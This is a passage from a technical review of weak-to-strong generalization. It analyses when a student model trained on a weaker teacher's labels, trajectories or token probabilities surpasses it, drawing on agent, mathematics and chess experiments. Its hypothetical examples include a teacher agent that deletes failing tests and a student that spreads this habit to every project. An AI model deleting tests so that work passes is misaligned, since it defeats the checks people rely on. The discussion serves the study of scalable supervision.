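When an error ends the attempt, the student does better than its teacher on tasks of up to 58 steps and worse on longer ones. To match the teacher at 100 steps, it could make a harmful error on at most about one step in 1,700. At that rate, a test of 500 single decisions would usually contain no harmful errors, so it couldn't distinguish a student that meets this standard from one that doesn't.

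An accuracy score gives the same weight to a mistake that version control can undo and to the loss of a database without a backup.

### Testing the student in the wrong states

The drop in accuracy in unlabelled states, described earlier, can turn a gain into a loss even if every error is minor. Suppose each error loses one point and the student behaves as before until it first departs from its teacher. After that, it makes harmful errors on 5% of steps instead of 0.1%, while still finding improvements on 3%. On recorded states from the teacher's attempts, the student would appear to lead by 2.9 points over 100 steps. In its own attempts, however, only about 31 of the 100 steps come before or at the first departure, so its total advantage is 31 × 0.029 − 69 × 0.02, or about −0.5 points.

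Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch. A policy can have a positive average advantage in the old policy's states and a negative one in the states it reaches itself. The lemma holds for any two policies, so the student and teacher can swap roles, but either version requires letting the student act. Although the swapped version averages over the teacher's states, its advantages depend on what happens when the student finishes the attempt.

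Their remedy is to change policies gradually. At each step, there is a small probability α that the new policy chooses the action, and otherwise the old policy does. If the new policy has a positive average advantage in the old policy's states, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, because most departures then happen in states that the old policy reached on its own. With α = 1, the new policy chooses every action, and performance can fall sharply.

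Good results on the teacher's trajectories can justify letting the student make occasional choices while the teacher handles the rest, but not letting it work alone for 100 steps. A student that makes only a few choices, however, delivers only a small part of its possible gain.

### A guarantee without a gain

The two main results behind the carry-over view are hard to combine. The misfit bound guarantees a gain only if the student stays some distance from its weak labels. The log-loss theorem applies only to a student that can represent its teacher exactly, and such a student stops departing from its teacher as the data grows.

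Foster and colleagues' theorem limits how far the student can surpass its teacher as well as how far it can fall short, because it bounds the probability that the two disagree at least once in an attempt. In the earlier example with a thousand trajectories, the student's success rate is therefore within 14 percentage points of its teacher's. With 10,000 trajectories, it is within 1.4 points. Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for single predictions, where the student's improvement is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the teacher.

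So a student that fits its teacher perfectly has a guarantee that holds at any length, but it gains nothing. To gain, it must depart from its teacher, and the guarantee doesn't cover those departures. This is an inference from combining the two results, not a theorem in either paper. Gains may still survive in long tasks, but these two theorems can't jointly guarantee them.

When a large student model trains on few trajectories, the limit on its gain is loose, and it may not yet have copied its teacher even if it could. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists what keeps a student from absorbing its teacher's errors in earlier theories: greater capacity, stronger or different regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), or stopping training early. It then examines whether a student with the same capacity as its teacher can outperform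 it without any of these, and how the result depends on the number of weakly labelled inputs.

A student can improve greatly on its teacher while still being far from a perfect copy of it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks, where wider networks are stronger models. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of its teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. With other stopping times or target functions, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

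A student can also be far from its teacher without doing worse. In the 100-step example, the student departs from its teacher at least once in 96% of attempts, whether a harmful error loses one point or ends the attempt. By Foster and colleagues' measure, the student is equally far from its teacher in both cases, yet it leads by 2.9 points in one and trails by 2.0 in the other. The distance limits the size of the difference in score, and the advantages determine whether the student gains or loses.

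Weak labels alone may not be enough to tell whether a student's departure from its teacher is an improvement. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, but different correct answers. The student can't represent one component of its teacher's answers, so it leaves that component out. This raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the situation where the component is part of the correct answers, and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the situation where the component is part of the teacher's error.

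The student departs from its teacher in the same way in both situations, so without any correct labels, every method of predicting whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The misfit bound avoids this problem by assuming that the student can represent the truth, an assumption we can't confirm from weak labels.

### Whether a stronger student copies more errors

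If departures are valuable, it matters whether they become rarer as students improve. The alignment researcher Demski argues in the essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (November 2025) that they eventually do. Demski starts from the condition Lang and colleagues identified, that the student can't fit its teacher's mistakes without making other errors, and compares it to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns almost what a corrected edition would teach.

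The student's gain over its teacher is odd from a Bayesian perspective, because learning usually works best when one of the learner's hypotheses fits the data well. A stronger student has more hypotheses, and one of them may be an accurate model of its teacher, including the teacher's typos. With enough weak labels, the student will settle on that hypothesis. Demski therefore expects the gain to disappear when the student is strong enough relative to its teacher.

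In EleutherAI's account of the same contest, the weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. An invented example shows how quickly the evidence can outweigh the prior. Suppose a student starts with odds of a million to one that its labels come from a competent programmer who occasionally slips, rather than from one who always deletes failing tests. In the training data, the teacher deletes every test that fails. The habitual deleter would do this every time, and the competent programmer would do it 5% of the time. Each deletion therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the habitual deleter by 20, so five deletions overturn the prior. Overturning initial odds of a billion to one would take seven.

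Burns and colleagues agree that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than its teacher. On reward modelling, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes the same sequence in small image-style networks, where a student with abundant data first corrects wrong labels but can get worse if trained for too long.

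But in the 2023 experiments, contrary to Demski's prediction, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Demski's essay offers a possible reason. Imitating a weak system exactly can take far more power than the system itself has, just as emulating an old games console takes a much faster computer. The 2023 students may have been strong enough to do the task but not to model the particular ways a small network fails.

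Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher is easy to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could fit its weak labels by repeating that answer. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. They warn that future models, having learned from so much human writing, may be very good at predicting what people say, so results with small teacher models may overstate how well human supervision will work.

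Long tasks may also make imitation easier. When a student trains on turn 40 of a recorded attempt, its input contains the teacher's previous 39 actions. These can reveal a great deal about the teacher's habits, so the teacher's later errors may be easier to predict than errors in isolated examples. No experiment described here measures this effect, and it might weaken when the student acts alone, because the history then contains the student's own actions.

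Demski suggests treating weak labels as limited evidence, so that each label shifts the student's beliefs only slightly and the total influence of all the labels has a fixed maximum. In the example of the deleted tests, if the labels could never shift the odds by more than a factor of 1,000, the competent programmer would remain the favourite by 1,000 to one. Demski concedes that the formal details are unfinished. Such a limit would also be a drawback in long tasks, since the theorem of Foster and colleagues relies on the extra examples in longer trajectories to reduce the error per step.

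### Errors that average out and errors that recur

Demski's argument applies to errors that the student can predict. If the teacher's errors are random, even an ideal learner can do no better than treat them as noise. Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random errors in a controlled experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computed for each question. The weak teachers received only some of the features and the student received all of them, so the student could copy any teacher exactly.

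The student barely improved on these teachers. It became substantially more accurate than its labels when it was trained instead on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teachers' accuracy. When random flips were added to the labels of a teacher that saw 300 features, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

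Li and Cai give a formula for this separation when the student is a linear model fitted as closely as possible to its labels. The student's squared error is the error it would have with correct labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. Two sets of teachers with the same average squared error of 5 can therefore produce students with errors of 3 and 6. The student with an error of 6 does worse than its teachers because the error it copies from them and the error it would have with correct labels add up to more than 5.

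The deciding factor for an agent is whether the teacher makes the same mistake each time it faces the same kind of decision. Suppose the teacher is wrong 30% of the time at a certain decision, independently in each trajectory. In 25 trajectories, the wrong action will be in the majority less than 2% of the time, and even less often with more trajectories. If the teacher is instead always wrong at three decisions out of ten, every trajectory will show the wrong action at those three, however many trajectories the student sees.

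The difference grows with the length of the task. The weak teacher in the earlier example is right on 95% of steps and finishes 7.7% of 50-step tasks. If its errors are independent and the student always takes the most common action, the student could finish nearly every task. If the teacher is instead always wrong on a kind of decision that makes up one step in 20, and the student copies it, the student also finishes 7.7%. If three of the five percentage points of error are independent and two are systematic, a student that removed only the independent errors would be right on 98% of steps and finish 36% of tasks. Measured against a ceiling of 100%, its PGR would be 0.6 on single steps but only 0.31 on 50-step tasks.

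An agent can still repeat its teacher's errors even when they are independent. A classifier normally reports its most probable answer, so a student that has learned a 70–30 split in favour of the right answer will give that answer. Language models often pick outputs at random, weighted by the probabilities they have learned, and an agent that did this would repeat the teacher's error 30% of the time. It has to favour its most probable actions to benefit from the averaging. This is also the usual explanation for chess models that outplay the people whose games they trained on.

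Yao and colleagues build a similar preference into training. The usual loss heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to any answer to which its teacher gives a high one, so the student spreads its probability widely. Their alternative, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, lets the student concentrate on the answers with the highest probability under its teacher. They also prove a version of the misfit bound for this loss, again assuming a convex set of functions that contains the true one. In most of their experiments, reversed losses produced better students than the usual losses and were less sensitive to noisy labels.

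This doesn't help when the teacher is confidently wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the student's inputs differ from its training data, as an agent's usually do. Systematic errors are also common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that existing theory generally assumes clean data, although weak teachers and the data they label often share biases, such as links to demographic groups or to how the data was collected.

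In the performance-difference lemma, an error that the student copies in the same state has an advantage of zero. Copied errors therefore keep a student below its ceiling, but they can't by themselves make it worse than its teacher. To fall below the teacher, the student has to make worse choices than the teacher would have made in the same state. It can do this by applying a bad habit more widely than the teacher does. For example, if the teacher deletes failing tests only in small scripts, where little depends on them, the student may learn to delete them in every project.

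## Whether weak trajectories suffice without a correct outcome signal

An outcome signal is a correct score for a finished attempt, such as the result of running a project's tests or checking an answer against a key. It doesn't come from the weak teacher, but it can account for much of the gain attributed to weak supervision. If a teacher usually fails and its student trains only on the successes, the student learns from data far better than the teacher's average attempt. Students have beaten weaker teachers at agent tasks, written mathematics and chess, but how much they relied on outcome signals varied widely.

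### A weak agent's attempts, scored by the environment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the agent experiment closest to the 2023 design. The teacher was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the student was the 13-billion-parameter version. The experiment used three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a request. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments, such as testing whether something conducts electricity. In AlfWorld, it does household chores. WebShop and ScienceWorld score a finished attempt from 0 to 1, while AlfWorld gives only 0 or 1.

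Ye and colleagues first trained the teacher on expert trajectories. The teacher then attempted each training task several times with varied sampling settings, which produced both successes and failures. The researchers merged the attempts at each task into a tree. Two attempts share a branch while the teacher takes exactly the same actions after similar observations, and split where the actions differ. The researchers stored the environment's score for each attempt at the end of its branch.

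Suppose two attempts to buy a red jacket begin with the same search. One then opens a blue jacket and ends with a score of 0.3, while the other opens a red one and ends with 0.9. The shared search can't explain the difference in scores, so the choice of which jacket to open probably does.

Ye and colleagues tried two ways of training the student on these trees. One uses direct preference optimization, which makes the better-scoring continuation at a split more probable relative to the worse one. A penalty keeps the student close to a reference model. The other method, Monte Carlo tree search, walks down the tree many times and at each split takes the branch with the highest value of:

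average score + γ · √(ln(total visits) / visits to this branch)

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely visited, and γ sets how strongly. After many walks, the method follows the branches with the best average scores from start to finish, and the student learns to imitate that path.

The table gives average scores multiplied by 100, with PGR in parentheses. The ceiling model is a student trained on expert trajectories and then taught to prefer them to its own attempts.

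| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student, expert trajectories only | 51.0 (0.35) | 53.6 (0.79) | 51.5 (0.47) |
| The same, then preferences from its own attempts | 52.0 (0.44) | 54.9 (0.87) | 53.7 (0.63) |
| Student, preferences from the teacher's tree | 53.2 (0.54) | 55.4 (0.90) | 56.0 (0.79) |
| Student, tree search on the teacher's tree | 56.9 (0.88) | 58.2 (1.08) | 57.5 (0.89) |
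| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

These PGR values are calculated from the scores because some percentages in the paper's text don't match the scores. The text gives 4.3% as the largest gain over the weak teacher from preference training, but that is the student's lead over the expert-trained student on WebShop. The text also gives a recovery of up to 39.4%, while the scores imply 54% to 90%.

Taken at face value, weak supervision worked at least as well here as on most of the 2023 classification tasks. But the exact values are uncertain because AlfWorld's test set has only 134 unfamiliar tasks. The teacher completed 60 of them, the two weakly supervised students 75 and 77, and the ceiling model 79. The students' lead over the teacher is fairly large, but their distance from the ceiling is within sampling error.

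PGR also depends on the choice of score. On WebShop, the preference method has a PGR of 0.54 by average score but 1.05 by success rate, because 97.0% of its attempts counted as successes, compared with 96.5% for the ceiling model. A poor purchase can apparently still count as a success. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the student bought a product that met only some of the requirements, and the attempt scored 0.5.

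On ScienceWorld, tree search scored 58.2 with six attempts per task, which is above the ceiling. With seven, the score fell to 54.9, below the ceiling. Ye and colleagues found a similar decline on the other two tasks when they added too many attempts. A PGR above 1 also means the ceiling model wasn't a true upper limit. It learned to prefer expert trajectories to its own attempts, but not to search a tree of scored attempts.

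Other pairs of models also showed gains. When the 13-billion-parameter model taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is smaller but more capable, the student scored about 14 points higher than its teacher on each task with tree search, compared with 6 to 10 points higher with expert trajectories alone. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 student also did better with either method than with expert trajectories alone.

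### How much the teacher contributed

The student's supervision was only partly weak. The weak teacher supplied the actions, but the environment scored every attempt correctly, and those scores determined which actions the student should prefer. Ye and colleagues also trained on random pairs of attempts instead of pairs that split at a branch. They still used the environment's scores to pick the better attempt in each pair, so this comparison tests the value of the tree, not the value of weak supervision without scores.

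The tree search method is close to filtering. Attempts share a branch only if their actions are identical, so any complete path through the tree repeats the actions of one of the teacher's attempts. In effect, the search uses the environment's scores to pick one attempt per task for the student to imitate.

Filtering can greatly improve the data. If the AlfWorld teacher succeeded 45% of the time on every training task, independently on each attempt, at least one of six attempts would succeed on 97% of tasks. A student could then learn from almost entirely successful trajectories even though its teacher fails on most attempts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true share of tasks with at least one success is lower, but probably still well above 45%.

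This advantage shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. If the teacher completes 7.7% of 50-step tasks, as in the earlier example, at least one of six attempts would succeed on about 38% of them. On 200-step tasks the teacher would almost never succeed, so even perfect scoring would be of little use because it would give nearly every attempt a zero. Scores that give partial credit, as ScienceWorld's do for completing subgoals, would still separate better failures from worse ones.

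As with AggreVaTe, the scores also depend on how well the weak teacher can continue after an action, so the tree may steer the student away from good actions that the teacher can't follow up well.

The student may also have learned from experts. Ye and colleagues don't state which version of the student they started from, but one remark implies that it had already trained on expert trajectories. If so, much of its PGR didn't come from the weak teacher, since a student trained only on expert trajectories already has a PGR of 0.35, 0.79 and 0.47 on the three tasks. From that baseline, the preference method closed 30%, 55% and 60% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. These gains are still substantial, but the weak attempts would be improving an agent that had already learned the task from experts.

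The formula for the preference method uses the weak teacher as its reference model, whereas developers normally use the model from which training starts. If the formula is accurate, the method penalizes the student for departing from its teacher. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the student's ScienceWorld score from 54.9 to 49.2, which would fit the argument that a student has to depart from its teacher to gain.

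None of the runs trained the student to imitate all of the teacher's attempts without using scores, which would be the agent version of plain training on weak labels. The results therefore don't show how much the student learned from its teacher's behaviour and how much from the environment's scores. Ye and colleagues also didn't vary task length within an environment. The three environments differ in typical length, but also in subject, scoring and difficulty, so comparing PGR across them is weak evidence about the effect of task length.

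Their theorem doesn't fill this gap. It states that the student's shortfall from a very good policy shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows. It assumes that this policy exists, beats the expert-trained student and ranks every pair correctly, and that fitting the preferences better improves task performance. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. The proof also includes a term for the distance between the good policy and the weak teacher. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and the theorem's final form omits it.

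### Learning from weak chains of reasoning

A written solution to a mathematics problem is also sequential, since each line depends on earlier ones, although no environment responds after each line. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on weaker models' solutions. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they included a version that did not score those solutions.

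The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest specialized in mathematics. The teachers came from the same family and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each teacher wrote one solution of up to 4,096 tokens for every problem in a training set drawn from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The students learned to imitate either all of these solutions, only those with correct final answers, or only those with incorrect ones. The ceiling was the same student's performance after reinforcement learning on correct answers.

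The table shows average percentage accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Yuan and colleagues didn't report results for the incorrect-only version with the smallest teacher.

| Student and teacher | Student before training | Teacher | All solutions | Correct only | Incorrect only | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B from 0.5B | 30.7 | 21.3 | 31.8 | 41.7 | – | 49.3 |
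| 7B from 1.5B | 30.7 | 30.9 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| 14B from 7B | 35.9 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| 32B from 14B | 38.9 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

Unfiltered solutions were often enough for a large gain. The 7-billion-parameter student with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had a PGR of 0.80, calculated from these averages. Keeping only correct solutions raised it to 1.08. Filtering helped in all seven pairings of student and teacher that Yuan and colleagues tested, and one pairing showed a gain only with filtering. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter student ended up slightly below its 7-billion-parameter teacher.

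Students improved considerably even when trained on solutions with wrong answers. For example, one problem was to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten nested subsets of the numbers 1 to 10. The weak teacher found the right formula, the sum of (n + 1)¹⁰ for n from 1 to 10, but took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 when it is 5. The student used a wrong formula before training, but afterward it used the teacher's approach and got the arithmetic right.

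This is what we would expect from elicitation. The example also shows why a final score is a crude label for a long attempt, since almost every line of the teacher's wrong solution was usable.

Training on a weak enough teacher's solutions can still make the student worse. On MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 52.0% after it trained on all the solutions from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, but rose to 69.2% after it trained on only the correct ones. PGR is measured from the teacher's score, which was 32.2%, to the ceiling of 80.2%, so the student trained on all the solutions has a PGR of 0.41 even though its accuracy fell.

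The averages also overstate how much reasoning improved. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Learning to finish a solution properly helps users, but it doesn't require the student to reason better than its teacher. MATH is a cleaner comparison, because the untrained student was already at about the level of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Its MATH score rose from 60.2% to 71.2% after training on all of that teacher's solutions, and to 79.0% after training on only the correct ones.

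The recovery figures in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* need more caution than the accuracies. They use the same formula as PGR, but the paper calculates it for each benchmark separately and then averages the results. On the 40 AMC competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 65.0% and the 14-billion-parameter ceiling model scored 60.0%. The weakly trained student scored 57.5%, lower than both, but the formula gives it a recovery of 150% because the ceiling model also scored below the teacher. The paper reports an average recovery of 53% for this pairing, whereas calculating PGR from the average accuracies gives −0.14.

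Correct answers also played a role before the students' training began, because the teachers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with correct answers on MATH problems. The teachers may also have written solutions to problems they had already practised on, whereas the 2023 teachers labelled fresh examples. If so, their training solutions would be more accurate than their test scores suggest.

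The teacher's earlier training made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues also used teachers that had not gone through reinforcement learning. On MATH, a student reached 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher of this kind, and 71.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning. On AMC and on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, students of the larger teacher did worse than the teacher. So unfiltered weak solutions worked best when the teacher had already been trained with an outcome signal.

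Comparing the benchmarks gives a rough check on whether gains fade on harder problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and unfiltered solutions, PGR for the three students was 0.58, 0.52 and 0.48 on MATH, and 0.65, 0.51 and 0.42 on olympiad problems. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, PGR fell from 0.41 on MATH to 0.20 on olympiad problems. The gains therefore held up on harder problems when the teacher was reasonably competent, but not with the weakest teacher. Olympiad problems probably need longer solutions, but they also need better ideas, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

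### Chess models that outplay their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to play chess with no outcome signal to guide the training. The models learned to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. They were given no picture of the board, list of rules, or reward for winning. Each transcript ends with the game's result, but the training treated it as more text to predict.

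Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter models on games between chess players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76%, and one rated 450 points above scores about 93%. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

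The two models that succeeded did so only at low temperature, where a model almost always picks its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves according to the probabilities it has learned.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model can beat its best teacher only at low temperature. With unlimited data, the trained model's probabilities are the average of its teachers' probabilities. If the model samples from this average, its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. If it always picks the most probable move, it takes a majority vote among them instead.

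For example, suppose three players have ten possible moves in every position. Each player always finds the best move in a different third of positions and moves at random elsewhere, so each is right 40% of the time. Averaged across the players, the best move in any position has a probability of 40%, while each of the nine others has under 7%. A model that matches these probabilities is also right 40% of the time if it samples at a temperature of 1, but it is always right if it picks the most probable move.

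This works only if the teachers' mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied least in the dataset with the highest rating cap. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three models. The two successful models also stopped near the rating that the third could not exceed, so part of the limit may be that the models are small and play without seeing the board.

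The games averaged 38 moves, and the gain survived over that length. After about move 16, most positions in the dataset are unique, so the model could not simply count earlier players' moves there. It had to treat the position as similar to others, which is the kind of coverage expansion that Lang and colleagues describe. The theory doesn't explain this, because it assumes that positions during play match those in training. The study also did not compare shorter games with longer ones.

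They did check the model's choices in positions it reached itself. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, they compared its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same positions. According to Stockfish, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The gain was more than five points in some positions and small in many others. Most of it seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders.

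This is closer than accuracy on recorded games to the test that the performance-difference lemma requires. It only partly measures advantage, because Stockfish rates the position and not how the human teachers would have played on from it.

Unlike the usual strong student, the chess models started without any knowledge of chess, so the games could not elicit existing knowledge. Their advantage came from combining the games of a very large number of human teachers. A single weak model may supply much less variety.

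The theory does allow a gain from a single teacher whose errors are random. If that teacher is a language model, however, running it at low temperature would remove the same errors without training a student. A fair comparison would therefore test the student against its teacher at low temperature. In the mathematics experiments, the teachers already wrote their most probable solution to each problem, so the gains from unfiltered solutions must have come from something else, such as the student's own knowledge or mistakes that varied from problem to problem.

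### Where the correct information came from

The table orders the experiments by how directly correct outcomes shaped the student's training. The mathematics figures cover all seven student-teacher pairings.

| Experiment | Source of truth | Length of one attempt | Gain over the teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, tree search | Environment scores every attempt | Many actions, not varied | 10 to 17 points | 0.88 to 1.08 |
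| Ye and colleagues, preferences | Environment scores every attempt | Many actions, not varied | 6 to 14 points | 0.54 to 0.90 |
| Yuan and colleagues, correct solutions | Answer key selects the solutions | Solutions of up to 4,096 tokens | 3 to 20 points | 0.64 to 1.08 |
| Yuan and colleagues, all solutions | Correct answers only in the teacher's earlier training | Solutions of up to 4,096 tokens | −1 to 15 points | −0.14 to 0.83 |
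| Zhang and colleagues, chess | No reward in training | About 38 moves | About 500, 200 and 0 rating points | No ceiling measured |

Only the mathematics rows directly compare training with and without an answer key, because they use the same students, teachers and problems. The answer key made the gains larger and more reliable, but most of the gain was usually possible without it. The chess result shows that a student can also beat its teachers over dozens of dependent moves without learning from rewards, if the teachers' errors are varied enough.

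An agent in an environment is a harder case than a student writing a solution or a chess model, because it can damage the project or database it is working on. The student can return to an earlier line, and the chess model always has a legal position to play from. The environments that Ye and colleagues used would allow a fairly simple test. A student with no expert training could imitate all of the teacher's attempts, with and without the environment's scores, on tasks that differ only in the number of actions they require. If PGR on the logarithms of the success rates stayed level as the number of actions grew, even without the scores, weak trajectories would be enough on their own. If it fell only without the scores, the gain would depend on the outcome signal.

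## Whether a weak teacher can guide the student on the student's own outputs

On-policy distillation, like DAgger, has the teacher give feedback in the states that the student reaches. Here the student is a language model, and the teacher gives feedback on every token it writes. Developers normally use a teacher better than the student, but in 2026 several groups adapted the method to weaker teachers.

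### Matching the teacher token by token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher only reads it. At each point in the text, the teacher gives its probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If sₜ is the question plus everything the student has written before token t, the loss is:

loss = E[ Σₜ KL( student(· | sₜ) ‖ teacher(· | sₜ) ) ]

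KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. E is the average over answers the student writes itself. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas an outcome signal gives one score for the whole answer.

The on-policy distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*). Training therefore moves the student toward the teacher even if the student starts out better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Before training, the student, R1-Distill-7B, solved 56.7% of the problems, and its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, solved 51.3%. On-policy distillation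 lowered the student's score to roughly 50%.

### Agents that overtook their teacher

The same pull appears in agents, even when the teacher starts far ahead. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small students in the three environments that Ye and colleagues used. On the household chores, a Gemma student began at 16.5% success, while its much larger teacher began at 68.9%. The student rose to 82.8%, then fell back to 73.7% as training continued.

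Zhong and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two effects that work at different speeds. Distillation improves the student's weak decisions, but it also makes the student less likely to make good decisions that the teacher would not have made. When a Qwen student learned to heat an apple, the probability that it would go to the microwave rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87. The probability that it would then correctly heat the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076. The student still learned to complete the task because the improvement was larger than the loss.

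In their simplified model, success requires getting two decisions right. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 69% of the time. The student starts out getting one right 99% of the time and the other 10% of the time, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If the student improves on its weak decision much faster than it gets worse on its strong one, its success rate rises to 82% and then falls to the teacher's 69%. The imitation loss falls the whole time, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

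Once the student outperforms its teacher, every further update is weak supervision on the student's own states, and here those updates harmed the student. Zhong and colleagues examined 25 tasks that the Qwen student could do at its peak but not at the end of training. For each task, they took the earlier successful attempt and found the action whose probability had fallen most. The teacher disfavoured that action in 92% of cases.

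Stopping at the peak would not have kept all the gains, because success peaked at different times for different kinds of chore. A modified method raised final success by up to 15.2 percentage points over ordinary distillation. It ignored the teacher wherever the teacher gave an action from a successful attempt a lower probability than the student did, and it pushed that action's probability back up if it fell below 50%. But this method needs an outcome signal to identify which attempts succeeded.

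### Using the change in the teacher

A weak teacher's probabilities mix what it has learned about a task with the limits of a small model. Feng and colleagues separate the two by comparing the teacher with an earlier copy of itself, from before reinforcement learning. They call the difference the policy shift:

shift(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

The shift is positive for answers y that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

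Under certain assumptions, this difference is equivalent to the reward used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The difference in log-probability between this policy and the starting model is therefore reward/β minus a constant that is the same for all answers to a question, so it ranks those answers exactly as the reward does. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the measured difference reflects the reward only approximately.

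Their method, Direct-OPD, trains the student to maximize the average shift on its own answers, minus α times its KL divergence from its own starting point. In the ideal case, the trained student is:

π_student ∝ π_start · (π_after / π_before)^(1/α)

Suppose a student checks its result at a certain point 50% of the time, while the teacher did so 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 30% after. On-policy distillation, which imitates the trained teacher, would lower the student's rate to 30%. Direct-OPD with α = 1 would raise it to 79%, because reinforcement learning multiplied the teacher's odds of checking by almost four and Direct-OPD applies the same factor to the student's odds.

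The table shows the percentage of problems from two years of the competition that each model solved before and after training. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and the students with Direct-OPD.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1.5B) | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

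Qwen3-1.7B gained the most on AIME 2024, improving by ten points after about four hours of training on eight A100 processors. But it was about the teacher's size and started with a slightly lower score. The other two students were already better than the teacher, so their gains of five to six points on AIME 2024 are clearer evidence that a weak teacher can help.

Feng and colleagues also compared Direct-OPD with reinforcement learning on the strong model, the natural ceiling. A 1,500-step reinforcement learning run on 32 processors took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model and transferring its shift gave the larger model higher accuracy than training the larger model directly for the same number of steps. With another pair of models, the transfer matched the 63.5% that direct training reached on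 AIME 2025, a PGR of 1. This is less surprising here than in the 2023 experiments, because the small model's training had used correct answers throughout.

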